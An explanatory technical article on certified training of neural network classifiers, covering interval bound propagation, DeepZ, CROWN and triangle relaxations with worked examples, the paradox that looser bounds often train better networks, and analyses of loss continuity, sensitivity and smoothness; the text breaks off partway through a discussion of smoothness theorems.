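# The theory of certified training with convex relaxations

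## Robustness bounds and how networks are trained on them

Certified training trains neural networks so that a computer can prove their answers stay the same under small changes to the input. A neural network classifier passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers and returns one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until the answers are right on a large set of examples. The resulting networks are accurate, but an attacker can often change the answer by altering an image so little that a person would not notice. At every step, certified training computes a provable limit on how badly the network could do under any allowed change to the input, and adjusts the weights to improve that limit.

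The exact limit takes too long to compute for all but small networks. Certified training therefore uses a convex relaxation, a convex set that is easy to compute and contains every input-output pair of a layer or network. Bounds computed from this set are sound, meaning that the true value never exceeds them, but they may be loose.

### The worst-case loss

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of an input x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs form a box around x, and a network is robust at x if it assigns the correct class of x, y, to every input in the box. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, common radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

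Training needs a number to minimise, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, it is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summing over all wrong classes i.

The loss is small when the correct logit exceeds the others by a wide margin. If it is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, every difference zᵢ − z_y is negative and the answer is correct. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the inputs themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead set the goal as a min-max problem, a form with a long history in robust optimisation:

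minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over x′ in the box around x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and finding it requires the strongest possible attack on the network. The outer minimisation trains the network to reduce this loss.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output can compute |x| exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Here ReLU(v) = max(0, v) is the most common non-linear step in neural networks. An input of 0.5 with a radius of 1.5 gives the box [−1, 2], and the true range of the output on this box is [0, 2].

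To make this a two-class classifier, suppose the wrong logit minus the correct one is |x| − 2.5. At the original input, the difference is −2 and the loss is 0.127. The worst input in the box is x = 2, where the difference is −0.5 and the loss is 0.474. This loss is below 0.693, so the classifier is robust on the whole box.

### Why nobody computes it exactly during training

The worst case is easy to find by inspection with one input, but ReLUs make it hard to find with thousands of neurons. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box causes no difficulty. A neuron whose input can take either sign within the box is unstable. Fixing the sign of every unstable neuron's input makes the network linear, and a standard linear program then finds the maximum quickly. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

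Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built an early solver that avoids many of these splits. They also argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class NP and has no known fast general method. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. They also showed that the problem remains hard with a single layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

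The absolute-value network shows why verification is hard. Take a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some pairs. Give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network output the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all lines. The sum is convex in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger output never lowers the sum. The maximum therefore occurs at a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1 and the output is the number of lines between the points set to 0 and the points set to 1. Maximising the output means finding the split of the graph that cuts the most lines, which is the NP-hard max-cut problem. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, used a weighted version of this sum to prove that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one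 output, over any input region that contains an open set, so the hardness does not depend on the region being a box.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks after random noise with a fixed standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ is added to every weight. It proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no always-correct verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even with this noise. The theorem is about worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Still, exact solvers have also been slow in practice, and Reluplex could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons. Training would require an exact answer for every example, repeatedly, as the weights change.

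### Approximating from below and from above

Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the best attack that a search can find. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the point where the search ends. Because that point is in the box, its loss is at most the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

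The lower bound found by a search can be well below the true worst-case loss. In the small classifier above, a search that starts at x = −0.3 moves left, stops at x = −1 and reports a loss of 0.201, when the true worst case is 0.474. Restarts help here, and Mądry and colleagues found that searches from 100,000 random starting points ended at very similar losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show such a case in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For one image of an "eight", 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points found no misclassified image within radius 0.1, but an exhaustive search of the same box found one that the network classifies as a "two".

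Certified training computes a sound upper bound on the same maximum, the worst-case loss, and minimises that bound. If the bound is below ln 2, the network is robust to every attack within the box. The remaining problem is to find an upper bound that is fast enough to compute at every training step.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron and passes them from layer to layer. It is convenient to store each interval as a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, and IBP updates the box as follows:

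new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to Gowal and colleagues.

In the example, the input has centre 0.5 and radius 1.5. The first layer computes x and −x, so the centres become 0.5 and −0.5 and both radii stay at 1.5. The two intervals are [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. Applying the ReLU to their endpoints gives [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The last layer adds the two neurons, which gives [0, 3].

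The true maximum is 2, but IBP gives 3 because it lets the first neuron equal 2 while the second equals 1, which would require x to be 2 and −1 at once. IBP keeps only an interval for each neuron, so it doesn't track that both depend on the same x. Rewriting the network does not fix this, since no ReLU network for |x| gives exact IBP bounds on every box.

### Bounds that keep track of the input

Tighter relaxations bound each neuron by linear functions of its input instead of by constants. Let v be the input of an unstable neuron, with v between l < 0 and u > 0. The ReLU bends upwards, so on this interval it lies below the straight line that joins its two end points:

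ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

DeepZ, CROWN and the triangle relaxation all use this upper line. They differ in what they put underneath.

- DeepZ uses a parallel line through the origin, λv ≤ ReLU(v). The same bound also appears in the literature as CAP, Fast-Lin and Neurify.
- CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, picks one of two lines: 0 if −l ≥ u, and v otherwise.
- The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, 0 and v, together.

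Backsubstitution carries these lines through a deep network, starting at the output and working backwards. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, backsubstitution replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the layer before, and repeating the replacement eventually gives a linear function of the original input. The maximum of that function over the box is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Lower bounds work the same way with the roles of the lines reversed. Because the lines depend on the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, the full method has to compute those first, repeating this procedure at every layer. The advantage over IBP is that terms in the same input can cancel before the maximum is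 taken.

In the example, the first neuron has v = x, l = −1 and u = 2, so λ = 2/3. The second has v = −x, l = −2 and u = 1, so λ = 1/3. The two upper lines are (2/3)(x + 1) and (1/3)(−x + 2), and their sum is (x + 4)/3. On [−1, 2] this sum is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2. All three relaxations therefore give the exact maximum.

The lower bounds come out differently:

- DeepZ adds (2/3)x and −(1/3)x to get x/3, which falls to −1/3 at x = −1. Its interval is [−1/3, 2].
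- For CROWN, the first neuron has −l = 1 < u = 2, so the rule picks the line v = x. The second has −l = 2 ≥ u = 1, so the rule picks 0. The sum is x, which falls to −1, and the interval is [−1, 2].
- The triangle requires the first neuron to be at least max(0, x) and the second at least max(0, −x). Their sum is at least |x|, whose minimum is 0. The interval is [0, 2], which is exact.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
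|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IBP | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepZ | −1/3 | 2 | 7/3 |
| CROWN | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Triangle | 0 | 2 | 2 |

CROWN's lower bound is worse than that of IBP, the crudest of the four methods. For each neuron, CROWN's rule picks the lower line that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. That area is 1.5 for each of the two neurons, against 2 for DeepZ, but a small area at each neuron does not guarantee a good bound on their sum. Here the bound is worse because the rule picked 0 for one neuron and v for the other. If it had picked 0 for both, or v for both, the lower bound would have been exactly 0.

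Relaxations can therefore rarely be strictly ordered by tightness. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) notes that one relaxation is proven to be always tighter than the other for only a few pairs, although the ranking on real networks is fairly consistent in practice. But given the same l and u for every neuron, the triangle is at least as tight as the other three. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the triangle is the best possible convex relaxation of a single ReLU, and that DeepZ and CROWN are fast, approximate ways of solving the resulting problem.

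Tighter bounds take more computation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, reports certifying one input on a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. That is quick for a one-off check but slow for a training step. The triangle relaxation is slower still because it needs a linear program for each bound on each neuron. Salman and colleagues' experiments with it took more than 22 years of processor time.

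### From bounds to a training loss

The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the differences zᵢ − z_y, and it increases with each of them. Replacing every difference in the formula with an upper bound over the box therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) defines the certified loss this way.

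For the classifier with difference |x| − 2.5, IBP bounds the difference by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which gives a certified loss of 0.974. This is above 0.693, so IBP cannot certify the classifier even though it is robust. The other three relaxations give the exact worst case, a difference of −0.5 and a loss of 0.474. If the difference is instead −0.5 − |x|, the true maximum is again −0.5, but the bound now depends on the lower end of the interval for |x|. IBP gives −0.5 and DeepZ gives −1/6, so both certify the classifier, but CROWN gives +0.5 and fails.

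With more than two classes, the bound on the loss has a second source of slack. Each difference can have a different worst input, but the loss combines their bounds as if one input could achieve them all. Even exact bounds on the differences can therefore overstate the worst-case loss.

Bounding the logit differences directly can give a tighter bound than bounding each logit separately. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], the correct logit is h, and the wrong logit is h − 1. The wrong logit minus the correct one is always −1. Bounding the logits separately gives [0, 2] for the correct logit and [−1, 1] for the wrong one, so the upper bound on the difference is 1 − 0 = +1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this looseness by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction before they apply the bound.

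All these bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can minimise the certified loss like an ordinary loss. Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss. They begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ, typically to 1/2, and raise ε to its target. Training can lower the certified loss by making the network more robust, by tightening the bound, or by doing both. A tighter bound can lower the loss even if the network is no more robust than before.

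### The verifier used afterwards

After training, the network's robustness still has to be verified, and the verifier can use a different bound from the one used in training. Speed matters less at this stage because the weights are fixed and each test input needs to be verified only once.

An incomplete verifier computes a relaxation once and may fail to prove a true property, as IBP does with |x| − 2.5. A complete verifier decides every case given enough time, usually by splitting the problem and computing a fast bound on each piece (Baader, Müller et al., 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*). In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. On [−1, 0], the first neuron is always 0 and IBP bounds |x| by [0, 1]. On [0, 2], the second neuron is always 0 and IBP gives [0, 2]. Together the pieces give the exact range, so the verifier certifies the classifier. On a large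 network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Gowal and colleagues trained on IBP bounds but verified with a complete solver, allowing ten minutes per test image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on the networks' robustness. Jovanović and colleagues instead used the same relaxation for training and certification, which they found usually worked best among the relaxations they compared. Salman and colleagues note that exact verification is fast for networks trained on a relaxation and much slower for ones trained normally.

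Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a stated verifier proves robust, so it depends on both the network and the verifier. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the share that survives a PGD attack. These two bounds can be very far apart, as they were for a small MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained adversarially at radius 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.2% and it withstood PGD on 91.0% of test images, but CROWN, the most successful of the five relaxations they tried, could certify only 11.9%. Certified training of the same architecture reached a certified accuracy of at least 69.8% with every relaxation. The adversarially trained network may well have been robust on most of the 91.0%, but the relaxations were too loose to prove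 it.

### The choice of bound

Certified training requires choosing a bound on the worst-case loss to train on. Networks trained on loose IBP bounds have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter ones. This is surprising because a tight bound stays close to the worst-case loss, while a loose one penalises the network for failures that cannot happen. It is therefore unclear which bound is best for training, and why.

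## The finding that tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP certifies fewer inputs than any other common relaxation on a network trained in the ordinary way, but training on IBP bounds usually gives higher certified accuracy than training on tighter ones. This is called the paradox of certified training. Jovanović and colleagues found that no tighter relaxation they tried consistently beats IBP. They do not claim that every gain in tightness makes training worse, and their figures would not support that claim.

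The evidence below dates from 2018 to 2022. Later work got better results with CROWN than with IBP, and researchers retuned the old methods in 2026.

### The first comparisons

Earlier work suggested that high certified accuracy requires tight relaxations. Gowal and colleagues challenged this by comparing IBP with a method by Eric Wong and colleagues. Wong's method trains on CAP, the same bound as DeepZ. On MNIST at radius 0.2, an exact solver with a time limit certified 95.5% of test images for IBP and 92.7% for Wong's method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 32.0%, compared with a published 21.8% for Wong's method.

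The CIFAR-10 figure needs correcting because, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the IBP network was also trained on an adversarial loss. The paper reports that IBP reached 27.1% without that loss, which is still ahead of Wong's method. But at the smaller radius of 2/255, IBP did worse, with 50.0% against 53.9%.

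Speed could explain part of IBP's lead. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with Wong's method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore tune IBP extensively and use it on a larger network than Wong's method could handle. A fair test of the bounds has to use the same architecture for both methods.

### Measuring tightness

Jovanović and colleagues ran such a test with five relaxations: IBP, DeepZ, CROWN, hybrid box (hBox) and CROWN-IBP (R). hBox treats unstable neurons as IBP does but tracks how all other neurons depend on the input. CROWN-IBP (R) bounds the hidden neurons with IBP and uses CROWN only for the output.

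Proofs can rank only a few of these relaxations by tightness, so the researchers measured tightness instead. They took a small convolutional network trained normally on MNIST and, at each of 100 radii from 0 to 0.07, measured the share of test images that each relaxation could certify. Plotting this share against the radius gives a falling curve, and the area under it is the relaxation's tightness score.

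IBP scored 0.73 and CROWN 3.36, out of a maximum possible area of 7 (100% times 0.07). On average over these radii, IBP therefore certified about 10% of images and CROWN about 48%.

The scores depend on the network, so they can only be compared on the same one, but the ranking varies less. On eight networks, trained either normally or adversarially, the order from loosest to tightest was always IBP, hBox, DeepZ, CROWN. CROWN-IBP (R) always fell between IBP and DeepZ, but it was looser than hBox on three of the eight networks.

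### The results of training

The researchers then trained networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, next to the tightness score from the MNIST network above.

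| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
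| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP gives the best result in five of the six columns. On the convolutional MNIST network, it beats CROWN by 16.6 percentage points, although CROWN's tightness score is more than four times as high. But looser relaxations don't always give better results. On the fully connected MNIST network, hBox is the loosest relaxation after IBP and gives the worst result.

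### Why the result is puzzling

Suppose relaxation A is always at least as tight as relaxation B. Then, on any network, A certifies every input that B certifies. Jovanović and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 1 that the best certified accuracy achievable with A is at least as high as the best achievable with B.

The proof is short. Write C(θ, A) for the share of a fixed set of inputs that A certifies on the network with weights θ, and let θ_B be the weights that maximise C(θ, B). Then

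max C(θ, B) = C(θ_B, B) ≤ C(θ_B, A) ≤ max C(θ, A).

The first inequality holds because A certifies everything that B does on the same network. The second holds because θ_B is one of the weight choices available to A. So with a perfect optimiser, a tighter relaxation could not do worse.

The theorem covers hBox and IBP. Suppose x lies in [1, 2] and a network computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), which always equals 1. IBP subtracts the interval [1, 2] from [2, 3] and gets [0, 2]. Both neurons are stable, so hBox keeps them as functions of x and gets exactly 1. The two methods use the same bounds for unstable neurons, so hBox is never looser than IBP.

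Training nevertheless worked better with IBP, and hBox training even failed to find existing weights that give better hBox results. hBox certifies 74.0% of test images on the fully connected MNIST network trained with IBP, but only 57.0% on the same architecture trained with hBox. On the convolutional network, the figures are 86.8% and 83.7%.

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient-based optimisation finds worse weights for tighter relaxations. This is the natural reading, but the theorem does not quite prove it, because training minimises a certified loss, and the network with the lowest loss need not certify the most inputs. Suppose there are three inputs and two classes, and an input is certified if its loss is below 0.693. A network with certified losses of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 certifies all three inputs. A network with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 certifies only two, but its total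 loss is lower, so a perfect optimiser would find that network instead. Training with IBP might still produce the network that certifies all three, if IBP's looser bounds gave the other network a higher total loss. Training also uses only the training set, so the weights that are best there may do worse on test images.

For CROWN and IBP, the proof fails at the first inequality because CROWN is sometimes looser than IBP, as it was for |x|. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with IBP, IBP certifies 86.8% of test images and CROWN only 46.7%. The best possible network for CROWN could therefore, in principle, be worse than the best one for IBP.

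A small change to CROWN closes this loophole. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to CROWN's rule for choosing between the lower lines 0 and v. They prove that CROWN is never looser than IBP if it uses the line 0 for every unstable neuron. Theorem 1 then applies, so the best network for this version of CROWN is at least as good as the best one for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues tested this version and other modified relaxations on MNIST, and none beat IBP.

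### Early explanations

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise the network, forcing its weights to be so small that it can no longer fit the data well. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with Wong's method, raising the radius from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the norm of the second layer, which is the largest factor by which that layer can widen an interval. The norm did not grow, and it began to shrink slightly at a radius of about 0.2. The share of images that could not be certified rose at about the same time. When they trained with their own method, CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and this share did not rise much.

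This evidence is weak because it comes from one small network, and because small weights could be a symptom of poor training instead of its cause. The conjecture also contradicts the common intuition, noted in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), that a more precise relaxation should regularise less because it overestimates the worst case less.

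The other early guess was that tight relaxations are hard to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this guess to Balunović and Vechev (2020), whose *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* changed the training procedure instead of the relaxation. In their method, COLT, an adversary searches inside the convex relaxation for points that make verification fail. COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, against 54.0% for the best concurrent result. Tight relaxations already did fairly well at that small radius, though.

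Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, also pointed to optimisation as an explanation. As expected, tighter bounds gave a lower loss at the start of training, with 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 0.85 for CAP. But the best IBP network had the lowest test error, at 73.2%, against 75.8% for CROWN-IBP (R) and 73.9% for CAP. They proposed that the smoothness of the loss surface matters as well as the tightness of the bound. Jovanović and colleagues instead singled out jumps in the loss and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

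### CROWN-IBP, a partial way out

IBP has a problem of its own. Its bounds are very loose at the start of training, which can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to use a tighter bound early on and IBP later. At each step, it trains on a weighted average of two bounds on the logit differences:

β × (CROWN-IBP (R) bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound).

Both bounds are sound, so their average is too. The weight β normally starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the radius grows. The computation stays manageable because CROWN's backward pass runs only for the outputs, one per class, and not for every hidden neuron.

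In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.1%, while their best IBP network reached 29.2%. Jovanović and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage. CROWN-IBP beat IBP on four of their six combinations of dataset and network, and did slightly worse on the convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. On all six, it beat CROWN-IBP (R), which keeps β at 1 throughout training.

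This only partly resolves the paradox, because a network trained this way still finishes on pure IBP. The tighter bound helps by guiding the early part of training. At 2/255, however, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 to the end and reached 54.0%, against 44.8% for IBP.

### How far the evidence reaches

The paradox depends strongly on the radius. On the fully connected MNIST network, DeepZ beats IBP 92.5% to 89.5% at radius 0.1 and 85.1% to 82.4% at radius 0.2, but loses 64.2% to 74.0% at radius 0.3. On the convolutional network, the two are nearly equal at 0.1, and IBP leads at 0.2 and above. Jovanović and colleagues say that the paradox rarely appears at small radii, but on the convolutional FashionMNIST network IBP leads DeepZ by 7.9 points at 0.1.

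Certifying each network only with the relaxation it trained on may also understate how robust some of the networks are. The convolutional MNIST network trained on CROWN withstood PGD on 84.3% of test images at radius 0.3. Its true robust accuracy is at most that figure, which is below the 86.8% that IBP certified for the network trained on IBP, so the CROWN network is less robust. The network trained on DeepZ could be about as robust as the IBP network, since CROWN certifies it on 74.0% of images and PGD fails on 87.0%.

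The networks were small, with three to five layers, partly because CROWN needs a lot of memory. IBP also trained for longer on SVHN, with 2,200 passes through the data compared with 100 for hBox, DeepZ and CROWN, although the researchers report that longer training did not help these three.

Random variation matters for the closest results. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the IBP runs on MNIST and FashionMNIST with ten random seeds, but could not do this for the other relaxations. On the fully connected MNIST network, the reported 74.0% is the best of the ten runs, and the average is 70.7%, about the same as the single CROWN-IBP (R) run at 70.5%. On the fully connected FashionMNIST network, IBP averages 41.5%, which puts it just ahead of CROWN-IBP (R) instead of just behind.

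The large gap between IBP and the two tightest relaxations on the convolutional MNIST network is much more stable. The researchers repeated the comparison with eleven changes to the set-up, including other starting weights, learning rates and amounts of training data, and IBP led both DeepZ and CROWN by at least 15 points every time. Results on the fully connected network were less predictable. Doubling the learning rate cut IBP to 61.1%, below the 70.3% of CROWN-IBP (R).

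## How the choice of bound shapes the loss surface

Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill, using only the slope of the loss at the current weights. It therefore works poorly when the loss jumps or bends sharply between steps. In certified training the relaxation determines the loss, so a tight relaxation could produce a loss surface on which gradient descent makes little progress.

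Researchers have studied the continuity, smoothness and sensitivity of this surface. A loss is continuous if it never jumps as the weights change. It is smooth if the loss and its slope change little between training steps. Its sensitivity is the degree of the formula that links the output bound to a shift in the first layer's weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to continuity and sensitivity, while Lee and colleagues attribute it to smoothness.

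This kind of explanation is now standard. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes IBP's popularity to its favourable optimisation properties, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art methods still rely on IBP.

### Continuity

CROWN's bounds can jump even in a network with a single neuron. Take

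output = ReLU(x + w) + 1,

where x lies in [−1, 1] and training can change only w. The neuron's input v = x + w lies between l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so the neuron is unstable for w between −1 and 1. CROWN uses the lower line 0 if −l ≥ u, which here means w ≤ 0, and the lower bound on the output is then 1. For w just above 0, CROWN switches to the line v. That line falls to w − 1 at x = −1, so the bound on the output is w. As w passes 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides.

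Suppose the goal of training is to raise this bound, as it would be if the output were the correct logit minus the wrong one. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so gradient descent increases w. In this direction, the bound doesn't reach 1 until w = 1. Lowering w by just 0.1, to 0, would also raise the bound to 1, but the slope at w = 0.1 doesn't indicate this.

The jump can be much larger when the neuron's input has a wider range. *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022) gives the example of a neuron whose input initially ranges from l = −5 to u = 8. As u shrinks, CROWN uses the line v as the neuron's lower bound until u reaches 5, then switches to the line 0. At v = −5, the switch raises this bound from −5 to 0.

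hBox, which treats unstable neurons as IBP does and tracks the others exactly, jumps for a different reason. Take two identical neurons that both compute ReLU(x + w), with x again in [−1, 1], and subtract one from the other. The output is always 0. For w ≥ 1 both neurons are stable, so hBox tracks them, they cancel, and the lower bound is exactly 0. For w just below 1 both are unstable. hBox then lets each of them lie anywhere in [0, 1 + w], regardless of the other, and the lower bound is −(1 + w), which is almost −2. The bound therefore jumps by 2 at w = 1. IBP gives the same −(1 + w) below w = 1 but stays at −2 above it. hBox jumps at the point where it becomes tighter than IBP.

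The IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous in any network. IBP computes its bounds by adding, multiplying and applying ReLUs, which are all continuous operations. DeepZ uses different formulas for stable and unstable neurons, but the formulas agree where a neuron switches between the two. An unstable neuron lies between the lines λv and λ(v − l), with λ = u/(u − l). As l rises to 0, λ goes to 1 and both lines approach v, the exact formula for a neuron that is always active. As u falls to 0, λ goes to 0 and both lines approach 0, the exact formula for a neuron that is always off. Backsubstitution also switches between the upper and lower line when a neuron's coefficient changes sign, but the coefficient is 0 at that point, so the switch doesn't change the bound.

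Jovanović and colleagues used an argument from linear programming to prove that the triangle relaxation is also continuous. It is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, so tight bounds can be continuous. CROWN's bounds are discontinuous because it picks one of two lower lines, while the triangle relaxation keeps both.

The jumps also occur in networks of more realistic size. Jovanović and colleagues took a fully connected MNIST network trained normally, shifted all the first-layer weights along a gradient, and plotted the lower bound on one output at radius 0.15. The bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) jumped, while those from IBP and DeepZ did not. CROWN jumped much more often than CROWN-IBP (R), which applies CROWN's rule only when bounding the output.

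### Sensitivity

DeepZ avoids the jump in the network with two identical neurons, but its bound is quadratic in w. For w between −1 and 1, λ = (1 + w)/2 and the lower bound on the difference is λl = (w² − 1)/2, which reaches the correct value of 0 at w = 1. IBP and hBox give the straight line −(1 + w) on the same interval. In deeper networks, the formula for the DeepZ bound can be far more complicated than a quadratic.

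Jovanović and colleagues measure this by shifting the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and holding everything else fixed. Every bound then becomes a function of δ. Between the points where a neuron changes stability or a line switches, this function is a ratio of two polynomials, p(δ)/q(δ). The sensitivity is an upper limit on the degrees of p and q. If the bound is linear in δ, its slope predicts the effect of a step exactly. If the degrees are high, the bound can curve, which would make predictions from the slope less accurate.

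The degree is 1 for IBP at any depth. The bounds on the first layer are linear in δ. A ReLU either keeps an endpoint of the interval or replaces it with 0, and each later linear layer adds up endpoints with fixed weights, so neither raises the degree. The same holds for hBox.

For DeepZ the degree grows quickly. Suppose every layer has M neurons.

- In the first linear layer, v, l and u all have degree 1.
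- At the first ReLU, λ = u/(u − l) is a ratio of two expressions of degree 1, so λv has degree 2.
- The next linear layer adds M of these fractions. Adding fractions multiplies their denominators, as in 1/(1 + δ) + 1/(2 + δ) = (3 + 2δ)/((1 + δ)(2 + δ)). The degree can therefore reach 2M.
- At a later ReLU whose input has degree N, l and u are themselves fractions. This gives λ a degree of up to 2N and λv a degree of up to 3N. The linear layer that follows multiplies this by M.

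Each further pair of a ReLU and a linear layer thus multiplies the degree by 3M. If L is the total number of layers, counting ReLUs and linear layers separately, there are B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1 such pairs after the first three layers. The final degree is

2M × (3M)^B = 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

CROWN has the same degree as DeepZ. Its lower lines, 0 and v, do not raise the degree, but its upper line contains λ. CROWN-IBP (R) takes l and u from IBP, which keeps the degree of λ at 1, so each further pair raises the degree from N to only (N + 1)M. For five layers of width 100, the results are:

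| Relaxation | Continuous | Degree for L = 5, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | 1 |
| hBox | no | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | no | 20,100 |
| DeepZ | yes | 60,000 |
| CROWN | no | 60,000 |

IBP is the only one of the five that is both continuous and of degree 1. The derivation assumes every layer has unstable neurons, but at a small radius most neurons are stable, and DeepZ treats these exactly, without λ. Jovanović and colleagues use this to explain why DeepZ trains well on MNIST at radius 0.1.

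### Smoothness

Lee and colleagues measured how the loss behaves along the path that training actually takes. Lee's slides on the work give three measures:

- Loss variation is the change in the loss along the direction of the next step, up to five times the length of that step.
- Gradient difference is the length of ∇L(θₜ) − ∇L(θₜ₊₁), the change in the gradient from one step to the next.
- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between those two gradients.

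The models were trained on CIFAR-10, with the radius increasing gradually to 8/255 between the 10th and 130th epochs. CAP, which uses the same bound as DeepZ, and CROWN-IBP (R) began with lower losses than IBP but ended with higher ones. Loss variation stayed small throughout training for IBP but was large for the other two. Gradients were most unstable early in training for CAP and in the middle for CROWN-IBP (R).

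Lee and colleagues support these measurements with two theorems. The first is about how much one step of gradient descent improves the loss at the target radius. For a suitable step size,

new loss ≤ old loss × (1 − μ cos²φ / (2‖Hu‖)).

μ is a constant that limits how flat the loss can be while it is still high, and φ is the angle between the gradient at the current radius and the gradient at the target radius. H is the matrix of second derivatives, u is the direction of the step, and ‖Hu‖ is roughly how much the gradient changes per unit of distance moved. The theorem guarantees less progress when the gradient changes more.

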